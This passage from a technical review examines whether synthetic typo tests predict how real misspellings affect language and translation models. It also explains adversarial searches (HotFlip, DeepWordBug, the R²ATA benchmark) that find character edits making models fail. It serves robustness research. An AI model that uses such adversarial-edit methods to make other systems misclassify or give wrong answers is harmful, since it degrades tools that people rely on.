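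In a third attempt, described in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020) used a different remedy. They trained transformers on up to 29 million sentence pairs and split the same word into different fragments from one sentence to the next, so that the systems got used to unusual fragments. When a program misspelled 10% of the words, English-to-French systems trained this way kept 88% of their score on clean text, compared with 82% for ordinary systems. The remedy brought no consistent improvement on Reddit posts and restaurant reviews. Niu and colleagues suggest that the training data, which for French included text from the web, may already have contained the common human misspellings.

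That may be right, but their test could hardly have shown an improvement anyway. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) cites an estimate that about 2.2% of the English words in the MTNT posts are misspelled. If the benefit shrinks in proportion to the error rate, the six-point advantage at 10% becomes 1.4% of the score, or about half a BLEU point, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.9 for scores on those posts. MTNT also has no corrected version of each post, so nobody can separate the effect of the misspellings from the effect of everything else. Null results on Reddit posts are therefore weak evidence about typos.

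### Systems trained on far more text

The two original studies used small training sets, with only 210,000 German sentence pairs in Belinkov and Bisk's. In *Revisiting Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Passban, Saladi and Liu (2020) argued that results from small datasets may not hold for larger systems, and trained transformers on 4.5 million English–German pairs. They report no loss of quality when up to 10% of the test words contained errors. But they trained on real misspellings, so their result doesn't show whether training on synthetic noise helps models handle natural errors.

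Peters and Martins measured how much had changed by 2024. They compared OPUS, a family of small transformers each trained from scratch on one language pair, with three larger systems: NLLB, a translation model for 202 languages; Tower, a language model adapted for translation; and GPT-3.5. They damaged between 10% and 100% of the words in a clean test set and measured the loss in quality with COMET, which uses a trained model to compare a translation with the source and with a human translation. They then fitted a straight line to the losses to estimate the loss for text with an error in every word. They also translated posts, mostly from Twitter, and versions of the same posts that people had cleaned up by hand, and estimated the loss in quality without reference translations. The figures below are for English into German.

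| System | Clean score | Loss with a neighbouring-key typo in every word | Loss with a letter dropped from every word | Loss on real posts, compared with cleaned ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 84.6 | 74.1 | 69.4 | 6.5 |
| NLLB | 87.8 | 26.2 | 22.1 | 2.7 |
| Tower | 88.2 | 28.6 | 18.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.5 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 1.2 |

On clean text, the models scored within four points of each other, but OPUS lost at least nine times as many points as GPT-3.5 when every word contained a typo, and more than five times as many on real posts. On those posts, OPUS lost the most and GPT-3.5 the least in all four translation directions that Peters and Martins tested. GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date, kept most of its quality on text that would have made the systems in the earlier studies produce gibberish. NLLB and Tower were built without any technique designed for robustness.

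Nobody has established what makes the larger systems robust. Size and the number of languages may contribute, but neither is sufficient. Peters and Martins compared versions of two multilingual models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, and swapped letters reduced one model's translation quality nearly as much as they reduced OPUS's. Exposure to misspelled web text may also contribute, but their experiments don't isolate its effect.

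Spelling correction has also become much less useful. On heavily damaged English text, a neural corrector raised the COMET score of OPUS's French translations by more than 40 points but slightly lowered the score of GPT-3.5's. On the Reddit posts, both correctors that Peters and Martins tried lowered every system's score by at least a point because they changed unusual words that were not mistakes.

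The absolute losses in the older experiments therefore can't be used to predict how much a current language model will lose. But current models may well share the older models' tendency to become robust only to the kinds of noise they were trained on. If a developer trains a model on the output of a public typo generator, its score on that generator's typos could rise sharply without any improvement on human errors, just as charCNN went from 6.40 to 33.28 on neighbouring-key typos without improving on natural ones. Peters and Martins still describe the transfer from synthetic training noise to natural errors as an open question.

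In one translation experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that natural errors did no less damage than random ones, even though language models trained on web text have seen many human misspellings. They gave a small Gemma 3 model sentences to translate in four languages, with random typos, typos from their keyboard-based generator MulTypo, or typos from word pairs in the Wikipedia collection WikiTypo.

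| Typo rate | Random typos | MulTypo | WikiTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.5 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| 40% | 30.2 | 31.4 | 28.1 |
| 70% | 24.2 | 29.7 | 22.5 |

At a rate of 10%, the source of the errors made almost no difference. At higher rates, WikiTypo's edits, taken from Wikipedia, harmed translation the most and MulTypo's typos the least. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of WikiTypo's edits also change the meaning. Until someone repeats the comparison without those edits, the greater harm can't be attributed to the way people misspell.

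## Checking whether synthetic typo tests score and rank language models as real errors do

A synthetic typo test can rank models correctly but misestimate how much real typos lower their scores, or the reverse. Models can be ranked by their scores on misspelled text or by how much misspellings lower their scores, and a synthetic test may predict one ranking but not the other.

### Rank correlation for five models

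The invented figures below show percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Clean | Real errors | Synthetic errors | Loss from real errors | Loss from synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 84 | 78 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 84 | 82 | 71 | 2 | 13 |
| C | 80 | 79 | 74 | 1 | 6 |
| D | 78 | 75 | 62 | 3 | 16 |
| E | 75 | 70 | 66 | 5 | 9 |

Spearman's rank correlation, the most common kind, uses the difference d between each model's two ranks:

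ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n, the number of models, is 5. Ordered by score, the models are A, B, C, D, E with real errors and A, C, B, E, D with synthetic ones. Four models move by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Ordered from smallest to largest loss, they are C, B, D, A, E with real errors and C, E, A, B, D with synthetic ones, so Σd² is 18 and ρ is 0.1. The synthetic test predicts the order of the scores well but hardly predicts the order of the losses.

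The models rank in exactly the same order by clean score as by score on real errors, so clean scores predict that ranking better than the synthetic test does. A high rank correlation with real-error scores is therefore evidence for a synthetic test only if it is higher than the correlation for clean scores.

The synthetic and natural rankings of five models can also agree by chance. Five models have 120 possible orders, so random rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.8 one time in 15. With four models, this would happen one time in six.

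When models score close together, chance can also lower the rank correlation. Suppose five models are spaced one point apart, and only one model in each neighbouring pair is right on 10% of 1,000 questions. The standard error of each gap is then about one point. A given pair would change order between two runs of the same test on different questions 27% of the time, so on average about one of the four neighbouring pairs would swap. One swap lowers ρ from 1 to 0.9, even though both runs use the same kind of errors.

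### Four models on retyped and synthetic questions

Ravichander and colleagues tested four question-answering models, all older than today's chatbots, on synthetic and natural keyboard errors. The table gives F1 scores, which award partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. Errors affected 23.9% of words in the synthetic questions and 7.4% in the retyped ones, so the last column scales down the F1 loss on the synthetic questions in proportion.

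| Model | Clean | Retyped | Synthetic | Loss, retyped | Loss, synthetic | Retyped loss predicted from synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.96 | 68.33 | 57.78 | 3.63 | 14.18 | 4.40 |
| BiDAF-ELMo | 75.38 | 73.32 | 63.80 | 2.06 | 11.58 | 3.59 |
| BERT | 84.66 | 81.84 | 73.64 | 2.82 | 11.02 | 3.42 |
| RoBERTa | 84.42 | 83.37 | 76.97 | 1.05 | 7.45 | 2.31 |

The models rank in the same order on the retyped and synthetic questions, so ρ is 1. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that synthetic sets "could act as a proxy for model selection". But ranking the models by their clean scores already gives a ρ of 0.8 with the retyped ranking, because only BERT and RoBERTa, which score almost the same on clean text, are in the wrong order. The synthetic questions improve on the clean scores only by correctly placing RoBERTa above BERT.

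Ranking the models by points lost gives less agreement between the retyped and synthetic questions. BERT and BiDAF-ELMo swap places, so the correlation is 0.8. When only exact matches count, it falls to 0.4, because BERT has the largest loss on the retyped questions (3.6 points) but only the third largest on the synthetic ones (11.0). These differences are small. BERT's exact-match loss on the retyped questions exceeds BiDAF-ELMo's by 1.8 points, or about 21 of the 1,190 questions.

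The synthetic questions predict the size of the loss least well. Even after the adjustment for error rates, they overestimate the loss for all four models. The average predicted loss is 3.4 points, while the average real loss is 2.4. For RoBERTa, the predicted loss is more than twice the real one. No single correction factor would fix this, because the ratio of synthetic to real loss ranges from 3.9 for BiDAF and BERT to 7.1 for RoBERTa.

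Synthetic errors can also understate the effect of real ones. In the same study, BERT's score fell by 7.6 points when a computer-generated voice read the questions to a speech recogniser, and by 17.5 points when people read them aloud.

The same study also put Wikipedia's common misspellings into 2,716 questions, and BERT scored 78.6 on them. Ravichander and colleagues report a drop of 6.1 points from BERT's score on the 1,190 clean questions, but the 2,716 questions can't all come from that smaller set. They probably come from the full development set, where BERT scores 88.8 on clean text, so the true drop may be nearer ten points.

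No published study seems to report a rank correlation between models' results on natural and synthetic typing errors, so the correlations here are calculated from published scores. The results from translation experiments are mixed. Three old systems ranked in the same order by score on natural and synthetic errors in German, but in the reverse order in Czech. Peters and Martins tested four newer systems translating English into German. The systems' ranking by quality lost was the same on real posts as on text with dropped letters (ρ = 1), and nearly the same as on text with neighbouring-key typos (ρ = 0.8).

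### Nine models on Wikipedia's errors

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues tested more models, with 0.2 to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on three tasks and measured how much its score dropped on misspelled test data in up to six languages. Averaged over tasks and languages, the drops ranged from 2.3 points for mT5-13B to 4.3 for BLOOM-7B.

Those averages mix errors from two sources. The errors in XNLI and SNIPS (short requests to a voice assistant) come from Wikipedia, while those in WikiANN, the name-recognition benchmark, are generated by a keyboard program. The table separates the two. Its first three columns of figures show losses in points, averaged over the languages each model ran on.

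| Model | XNLI (Wikipedia errors) | SNIPS (Wikipedia errors) | WikiANN (keyboard program) | Relative drop on WikiANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT5-13B | 4.37 | 0.34 | 1.94 | 4.3% |
| mT5-300M | 4.48 | 0.94 | 2.01 | 5.3% |
| mT5-3B | 5.14 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 5.3% |
| BLOOM-7B | 5.38 | 0.59 | 8.32 | 14.3% |
| mT5-1B | 5.48 | 0.52 | 2.06 | 3.9% |
| Falcon-7B | 5.70 | 0.62 | 4.69 | 9.3% |
| mT5-580M | 5.87 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 4.5% |
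| XLM-R | 6.12 | 0.54 | 3.43 | 3.9% |
| mBERT | 6.47 | 0.72 | 3.87 | 4.3% |

BLOOM has the worst overall average because of the synthetic errors in the names. If we average only the two tasks with Wikipedia errors, the losses range from 2.4 to 3.6 points and BLOOM moves from last place to fourth. Part of that may be because BLOOM ran on only four of the six languages.

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues conclude that the mT5 models are generally the most robust, but these models' small losses on names are partly a result of their low clean scores. They score between 38 and 53 on clean names, while mBERT scores about 90 and XLM-R about 88. As a share of the clean score, mBERT and mT5-13B lose the same amount.

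SNIPS can't rank the models, because they all get about 98 or 99% of the 1,400 clean requests right and the average losses are only 4 to 13 requests per language.

Across nine models, the losses on XNLI and WikiANN have a rank correlation of 0.55. The two datasets differ in task as well as in whether the errors are natural or synthetic, so the differences in ranking could come from the task or from the source of the errors.

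Zhao and colleagues report scores with and without typos for the small, medium and large instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. With errors from the MulTypo generator at a typo rate of 10%, the nine models' average scores ranked them in exactly the same order as their clean scores. The order also held on English XNLI, where about 14% of words contained an error and the models lost between 5 and 11 points.

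The models in both sets differ widely, with clean scores spanning 17 points in the first and 43 in the second. Models with closer scores can swap ranks, as two neighbouring pairs did in German XNLI, where the clean scores in each pair were within 0.7 points of each other. A synthetic test is useful for choosing a model only if it ranks such close models correctly, and these studies provide little evidence on whether it does.

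### One model, three sources of errors

Zhao and colleagues also compared random edits, WikiTypo and MulTypo on four tasks other than translation, using the same small Gemma 3 model. This is the most direct comparison of typo generators with natural errors. Each cell below gives the scores for random edits, WikiTypo and MulTypo, in that order.

| Task | Typo rate 10% | Typo rate 40% | Typo rate 70% |
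|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (XNLI) | 56.3 / 57.7 / 55.8 | 48.8 / 50.2 / 49.3 | 40.7 / 38.8 / 43.2 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 74.8 / 73.1 / 76.6 | 63.2 / 63.6 / 64.9 | 56.2 / 52.7 / 61.9 |
| Knowledge questions (MMMLU) | 35.7 / 37.8 / 43.4 | 33.2 / 33.9 / 37.5 | 30.6 / 30.5 / 31.3 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 46.9 / 53.3 / 53.8 | 26.0 / 36.2 / 42.7 | 12.0 / 16.4 / 38.8 |
| Translation (Flores200) | 35.5 / 35.2 / 35.4 | 30.2 / 28.1 / 31.4 | 24.2 / 22.5 / 29.7 |

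In Zhao and colleagues' table, MulTypo's score is above those for both random edits and WikiTypo in 12 of the 15 cells, between them in two and below both in one. Averaged over the five tasks, WikiTypo's score is the middle one at typo rates of 10% and 40%. Zhao and colleagues nonetheless write that MulTypo's results generally lie between the other two, and they take this as support for MulTypo's realism. The mismatch appears in both the preprint and the published version.

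If Wikipedia's errors are the standard, random edits imitate their effect better than MulTypo does. The score with random edits is closer to the Wikipedia score in 11 of the 15 cells. At a rate of 10%, the average difference from the Wikipedia score is 2.4 points for random edits and 2.3 for MulTypo. At 70%, it is still 2.3 points for random edits but 8.8 for MulTypo. Half of MulTypo's 8.8 points comes from mathematics, where its score is 22 points above the Wikipedia score.

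There are several reasons not to conclude that MulTypo is too gentle:

- WikiTypo's changes of meaning lower the score for a reason unrelated to spelling.
- MulTypo protects numbers and the other two sources may not, which could explain part of the gap in mathematics.
- The three sources may have damaged different shares of words at the same nominal rate. When Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues used WikiTypo, a setting of 20% damaged only 9 to 15% of the words.

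The close agreement on knowledge questions at 70% isn't evidence that the sources are alike either, because all three scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. The table also has no scores on clean text, so it shows which errors did more harm but not how large the loss was. And because it covers a single model, it can't show whether MulTypo ranks models as real errors do.

Another single-model comparison points the opposite way from the 70% results. *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) tested LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by filling in hidden words over several passes instead of from left to right. It answered 37% of 400 school maths problems correctly when a program had swapped adjacent characters, and 76.5% when the problems contained entries from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings. The misspellings changed 16% of the words, which Yadav and colleagues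 describe as comparable to the swaps.

They attribute the gap to numbers, which are often scrambled by the swaps but aren't changed by the list of misspellings. All the numbers stayed intact after the swaps in only 46% of the problems. However, their own check casts some doubt on this explanation. They asked another model which swapped problems still had the same numbers and question. It picked 114, and LLaDA solved only 33% of them. That model's judgments barely agreed with the simple check for intact numbers, so they may be unreliable.

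The size of the gap is also suspect. Yadav and colleagues report that LLaDA scores 56% on clean problems, and misspellings shouldn't raise a model's accuracy by 20 points, so the runs probably differ in some other setting.

The two experiments show that "Wikipedia errors" is too vague to define a standard. The same generator could look too harsh compared with the list of common misspellings and too mild compared with WikiTypo's pairs, some of which change the meaning.

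### Tests of newer models

The 2026 tests that cover frontier models, or many models at once, use only synthetic errors, so they can't show whether users would see the differences they measure between models.

In *Brittlebench*, GPT-5 had the largest absolute drops despite a high clean score, and word-level changes such as typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores about as much as those of open models. GPT-5 ran in its minimal thinking mode to save money, so its result may not hold with more thinking. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on 100 examples per dataset. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, swapped letters lowered its score on school maths from 90% to 70%. With only 100 examples, a drop of that size is uncertain by about nine points either way, and a comparison between two models' drops is even more uncertain.

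*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 models classified requests by what the user wanted. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean text (71.8%), but it lost nearly nine times as many points to random typos as Qwen2.5-7B did. This suggests that accuracy on clean text poorly predicts how much accuracy a model loses to typos. But the test used 500 requests and one random draw of errors, and a ratio of two losses is unstable when the smaller loss amounts to a handful of requests.

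*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) put a typo in every second, third or fourth word of legal questions and found that the harm varied across the three models it tested. The paper suggests, on evidence it calls preliminary, that typos might change how models rank. It also reports that GPT-4.1-nano began several answers with "Likely a typo..." although the prompt asked for only the chosen options, so part of a measured drop in score can come from the format of the answers.

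### Are synthetic tests good enough?

Synthetic errors are easy to produce and work with any benchmark, and a tester can hold the error rate constant while changing one feature at a time. High error rates also make differences between models' losses easier to detect. Natural alternatives have serious faults too, as WikiTypo shows. Ravichander and colleagues recommend natural data wherever possible, but they still consider carefully built synthetic sets useful when nobody can collect natural data.

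However, scores differ more between typo generators than between most models. On mathematics at a typo rate of 70%, the same model's scores under random edits and under MulTypo differed by 27 points. It also matters which words contain the errors. BERT lost 11.7 points when all the nouns and adjectives in a question had synthetic errors, and 6.7 when all the function words did. A tester who has no real errors for comparison can't know which setting to trust. The larger losses from synthetic errors are also useful only if models keep the same ranking as the error rate rises, and ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did not on IFEval.

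On the present evidence, a synthetic test is a reasonable way to find out which kinds of tasks are harmed by typos, but a weak basis for telling users how many points they will lose. For choosing a model, clean scores provide most of the useful information. The only evidence that a synthetic test improves on them comes from the four models in NoiseQA, where it put one more pair in the same order as real errors did.

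### An experiment that would settle it

The experiment needs many models, because a correlation estimated from only a few is very imprecise. The table shows approximate 95% confidence intervals for an observed rank correlation of 0.8.

| Models tested | Confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.3 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.3 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.5 to 0.92 |
| 40 | 0.6 to 0.89 |

Twenty models are a sensible minimum. They should include current frontier models from several developers and several groups with nearly equal clean scores. The procedure could be as follows:

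1. Take 1,000 questions of about 30 words from several benchmarks. Have ten people type each question on their own phone or computer, with their usual autocorrection, and send it when they are satisfied. They should hear the question instead of reading it, so that the screen doesn't correct their spelling.
2. Remove versions in which the typist changed the wording or the answer, and split the rest into two groups with different typists.
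3. Make synthetic versions with random edits, a keyboard-based generator and a noise model fitted to other people's errors. Match the number of damaged words to the typed versions, and make a second set with errors in 40% of words.
4. Run every model on the clean, typed and synthetic versions.

The typing would take about 125 hours at 40 words a minute, a modest cost. Testers could reuse the typed questions for every later model until the questions leak into training data. The argument that natural errors are too expensive is therefore weaker for a shared benchmark than for a single team's private one.

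To test how well synthetic typos predict the size of the real loss, the researchers would fit a line from synthetic to real losses on 19 models, use it to predict the real loss of the twentieth, and repeat this with each model left out in turn. If a generator's predictions were off by less than, say, half a point on average, it would be accurate enough to use in advising users.

To check whether synthetic typos rank models by score loss as real errors do, evaluators would first correlate the models' losses on two sets of questions typed by people. This shows how consistent the ranking is when both sets contain real errors. Suppose that correlation is 0.7, the losses on two synthetic sets from the same generator correlate at 0.8, and the real and synthetic losses correlate at 0.6. Dividing 0.6 by the square root of 0.7 × 0.8 gives an estimated correlation of 0.8 without measurement noise.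 The raw correlation of 0.6 would then reflect the size of the test more than the quality of the generator.

A synthetic test is useful for ranking models by score only if it predicts their order on real errors better than their scores on clean text do. Researchers should also report how much accuracy is lost by choosing a model based on the synthetic test, because a rank correlation treats a swap between two nearly equal models like a swap between two very different ones. In the five-model example, A scores highest on both the synthetic test and real errors, so a buyer who relies on the synthetic test loses no accuracy. If A were too expensive, the buyer would choose C over B and lose three points of accuracy on real text.

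## Judging adversarial character changes against random and human errors

Tests include adversarial character changes only because those changes harmed a model's performance, so scores on them measure something different from scores on human or random typos, even when the misspelled string is the same.

### How a search finds a harmful typo

A search for an adversarial typo tries many candidate edits, measures or estimates how much each one worsens the model's output, and keeps the most damaging. It adds edits this way until the model answers incorrectly or the search reaches its limit. The early methods targeted text classifiers and differ mainly in how they find the most damaging edit.

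Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimated the harm from the model's gradients. The loss J rises as the model gives the right answer a lower probability. The estimated rise from replacing letter a with letter b is

∂J/∂b − ∂J/∂a

where both gradients refer to the same position in the text. One run of the model forwards and one backwards give this estimate for every possible substitution, whereas measuring the harm exactly would take a separate run for each. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto made the classifier label it science and technology instead of world news, with 95% confidence.

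*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepWordBug, a program that attacks a model using only its outputs. It scores each word by how much it affects the output, then misspells the highest-scoring words. With up to 30 edits per text, it cut a classifier's accuracy on news articles from 90.5% to 21.3%. Misspelling randomly chosen words cut accuracy only to 89.3%, which is hard to explain. The articles average 41 words and the classifier treats misspelled words as unknown, so 30 random edits should have hidden most of each article.

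In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) tried every allowed edit to a film review, stopping if one changed BERT's classification of its sentiment. An edit could swap, drop or add a letter, or replace one with a neighbouring key, inside a word of at least four letters. BERT got credit only if it classified the review correctly after every edit tried. Its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8% with one edit allowed, and to 24.6% with two. One review, "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", has more than 900 possible insertions alone.

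A model that recognises only whole words lost less accuracy than BERT, falling from 79.2% to 58.6% after one character change. It treats most misspellings of a word as the same unknown word, so the adversarial search has few distinct inputs to try. BERT splits each misspelling into different fragments, which gives the search more chances to find one that causes an error.

### Why the worst case is so much worse than the average

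Suppose a user makes exactly one typo in a question. Let P(e) be the probability of typo e, and let f(e) be 1 if the model answers wrongly after it and 0 otherwise. Then

- average failure rate = Σ P(e) × f(e)
- worst-case failure = the largest f(e)

Worst-case failure doesn't depend on how likely each typo is. If only one typo in a question is harmful, and it accounts for 1% of the typos people would make in that question, the average failure rate is 1%, but the worst-case failure rate is 100%, the same as if every typo were harmful.

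The same effect occurs with random typos. If each typo has a 3% chance of flipping an answer, the chance that at least one of 50 independent tries flips it is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%.

| Chance that one typo flips the answer | Worst of 10 tries | Worst of 50 tries | Worst of 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 3% | 26% | 78% | Over 99% |

Tries on the same question are not independent, because some questions are more fragile than others. Suppose typos flip the answers to a tenth of the questions 30% of the time and never flip the rest. The average is still 3%, but the worst of 50 tries flips only about 10% of the answers. Two models with the same average loss could have worst-case losses of 10% and 78%, so a tester can't calculate either kind of loss from the other.

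The measured worst case also depends on how thorough the search is. *Robust Encodings* (2020) points out that the number of possible misspelled versions grows exponentially with the length of the text. Ten words with 20 allowed spellings each give about ten trillion versions. A search that tries a few thousand can miss one that causes an error, so the accuracy it measures is only an upper limit on accuracy under all allowed typos.

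Searching for adversarial edits also makes faulty test items more common. If 1% of edits change a question's correct answer, 50 independent tries will include at least one such edit for about 39% of questions. The search tends to keep such an edit because the model's response is still scored against the original answer, which is now wrong.

Pruthi and colleagues checked 50 reviews that BERT had misclassified after an edit, and 48 still expressed the original sentiment. This is reassuring for film reviews, where one letter rarely changes the verdict, but less so for maths problems or multiple-choice questions.

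### Typing-like edits chosen to mislead a language model

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, limited their search to four slips: hitting a neighbouring key, doubling a letter, omitting a letter and adding an extra space. Each round of the search works as follows:

1. The program uses gradients to find the words with the most influence on the model's output.
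2. It makes a batch of candidates, each with one random slip in one of those words.
3. It measures how likely each candidate makes the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question."
4. It keeps the candidate that makes this reply most likely, then starts the next round from there.

The search looks for typos that make the model more likely to give up, and uses them as a proxy for typos that cause wrong answers. A search that checked the answers directly might find more damaging typos.

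Gan and colleagues ran the search on four small chat models: Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. They used GSM8K, MMLU and the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models.

| Benchmark | Clean | 1 edit | 2 edits | 4 edits | 8 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.5 | 27.6 | 25.3 | 19.7 | 14.4 |
| BBH | 39.4 | 36.1 | 33.3 | 29.9 | 26.4 |
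| MMLU | 44.3 | 41.2 | 39.8 | 37.2 | 33.7 |

Gan and colleagues compared four adversarially chosen edits with four random edits of the same kinds on three models, and the random edits did far less harm. Averaged over the benchmarks, random edits lowered scores by 2.6 points for Mistral-7B, 0.3 for Gemma-7B and 0.6 for Vicuna-33B, while chosen edits lowered them by 11.9, 8.3 and 9.7. (The paper gives 6.3 for Gemma-7B, but its averages differ by 8.3. Its clean MMLU score for Mistral-7B also differs by two points between two tables.) The chosen edits did about five times as much damage as the random ones to Mistral-7B and nearly 30 times as much to Gemma-7B, so no fixed factor converts one loss into the other. The three models rank in the same order under both kinds of edit, but three models are too few for that to mean much.

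Four random typos are also a small perturbation, and larger numbers of random errors can seriously reduce a 2026 model's accuracy. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* reports that random neighbouring-key typos, at a severity setting of 0.1, lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on GSM8K from 84.5% to 70.6%. Swapped letters lowered it to 56.9%.

### How far the chosen typos transfer

Gan and colleagues also tested larger models on the questions they had altered to mislead Mistral-7B. These are the GSM8K scores and the share retained, which is calculated from them.

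| Model | Clean | 1 edit | 4 edits | 8 edits | Share retained after 8 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (searched directly) | 43.7 | 38.6 | 27.1 | 19.2 | 44% |
| Vicuna-13B | 33.4 | 32.4 | 26.2 | 24.3 | 73% |
| Vicuna-33B | 38.2 | 35.3 | 26.4 | 22.5 | 59% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 68.5 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 78% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 72 | 68 | 62 | 58 | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 88 | 87 | 84 | 81 | 92% |

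The typos lowered every model's score, and Mistral-7B's fell by the largest percentage. The ChatGPT and GPT-4 scores come from only 100 questions per benchmark, so the smaller drops are uncertain by several points. Both models are also long out of date.

Gan and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 has human-level comprehension or that the typos are too slight for people to notice, though they draw both conclusions from the model's small losses. They didn't search for the typos that hurt GPT-4 most, so its worst case could be much lower than 81%, and they didn't test human readers.

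The altered questions are available as a fixed benchmark called R²ATA. Their typos were found by searching for ones that lowered the performance of an older, smaller model, so for any other model the benchmark measures neither average nor worst-case harm.

### Why a human-looking edit doesn't make a human-like test

Any of these slips could come from a hurried typist. What no typist does is try a batch of slips and send the most damaging one. The selection leaves traces when we look at all the edits together:

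- Extra spaces were the most common edit in R²ATA. The counts of human misspellings described earlier don't cover doubled spaces, so they can't show whether people make this slip nearly as often.
- Nouns received 49% of the edits, verbs 17% and adjectives 15%.
- In the maths problems, the search often edited words such as "much", "many" and "each". These are short, common words, whereas essay writers tend to misspell long, rare ones.

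Some edits also change the question. In one MMLU item, test-takers choose what an objective should not be from "Broad", "Achievable", "Measurable" and "Time-bound". The search turned the last option into "Tie-bound". The official answer is presumably "Broad", but a person who saw only the altered version could reasonably choose "Tie-bound".

### Chosen and random replacements at the same positions

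An adversarial search usually chooses both the place to edit and the replacement. In *How Perturbations Propagate* (September 2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues isolated the choice of replacement by changing text at random positions in 300 Wikipedia passages in two ways. In one version, they used gradients to list 50 harmful replacements, tried them all and kept the most harmful one. In the other, they put a random replacement at each position changed in the first version.

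Negative log-likelihood measured how badly each model predicted the altered text. It is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token before seeing it. Higher values are worse, and GPT-2 scored 3.92 on clean text.

| Model | Random, 5% of tokens | Chosen, up to 5% | Random, 30% of tokens | Chosen, up to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.81 | 5.38 | 8.52 | 11.03 |
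| GPT-2 XL | 4.29 | 4.89 | 8.29 | 10.34 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.92 | 4.48 | 8.61 | 9.80 |

Adversarially chosen replacements harmed all six tested models more than random ones did, and they caused larger changes in the text the models went on to write. For GPT-2, the increase over the clean score was about one and a half times as large as with random replacements. The gap depends on how many candidates the search considers. When 30% of tokens could be changed, GPT-2's score was 8.91 with one candidate per position and 11.65 with 100.

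The experiment shows that selection does harm that the position and number of edits don't explain, but it doesn't test typos, because it replaces whole tokens and can turn a word into an unrelated one. The models are also small: four versions of GPT-2, from 2019, and two Qwen2.5 models, the larger with 1.5 billion parameters. None was tested on answering questions.

Chan and colleagues tested character errors on GPT-2 without selecting them adversarially. One program replaced characters with random letters, digits and punctuation, and another replaced them with characters from neighbouring keys. The study measured output divergence as the edit distance between the model's continuations of the clean and altered text, scaled from 0 to 1.

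| Characters changed | Log-likelihood score, random characters | Log-likelihood score, neighbouring keys | Divergence, random characters | Divergence, neighbouring keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.10 | 5.91 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 30% | 7.21 | 7.19 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 6.73 | 6.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

Neighbouring-key errors were slightly less disruptive on most measures. The log-likelihood score is a poor guide to comprehension here because it seems to include the model's failure to predict the typos, which may be why the scores improve between 30% and 50%. Changing 5% of characters damages far more than 5% of words, so the worse results for character errors at 5% aren't comparable with those for adversarial replacements at 5%.

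### Four ways to measure naturalness

Researchers who design attacks often want their edits to look natural, but their aim isn't to imitate users. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) explains that attackers imitate typos so that a text looks badly written instead of suspicious. An edit can do this even if people rarely make it.

Edit distance is the easiest measure to calculate. Gao and colleagues capped it at 30 because people can read text with a few typos. But it is a poor guide to how human an error looks, since "mooP" is only one edit from "mood".

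Readers' judgements are a closer measure of how natural an attack looks, provided that readers also see unaltered text. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), readers suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the texts produced by word-swapping attacks and 21.4% of the original texts. An attack would therefore look as natural as the originals if readers suspected about 21% of its texts. The readers' ratings of MulTypo lack this comparison with unaltered text.

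A **noise model** fitted to people's errors gives the likelihood of each edit. *Domain specificity and data efficiency in typo tolerant spell checkers* (2023) estimates these likelihoods for each key from typos on GitHub. Substitutions made up 38.3% of the typos, and 9.4% of substitutions replaced an "o", which is about 3.6% of all typos. An edit's likelihood also depends on its position. Kuznetsov and Urdiales found that typos in their search data tended to fall towards the end of the string.

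Testers can also take the average log probability used to check a noise model and compare its value for adversarial edits with its value for human errors. Of the four measures, only likelihood gives the probability P(e) needed to calculate an average failure rate. But it scores each edit separately, so it can miss a pattern across edits, such as eight plausible typos that all fall on the most important words.

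One way to judge an adversarial misspelling is to check whether people have written it. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) used several attack programs to misspell offensive words, then searched for the misspellings in comments. For Reddit, they tested five words and counted a misspelling only if at least 50 people had used it.

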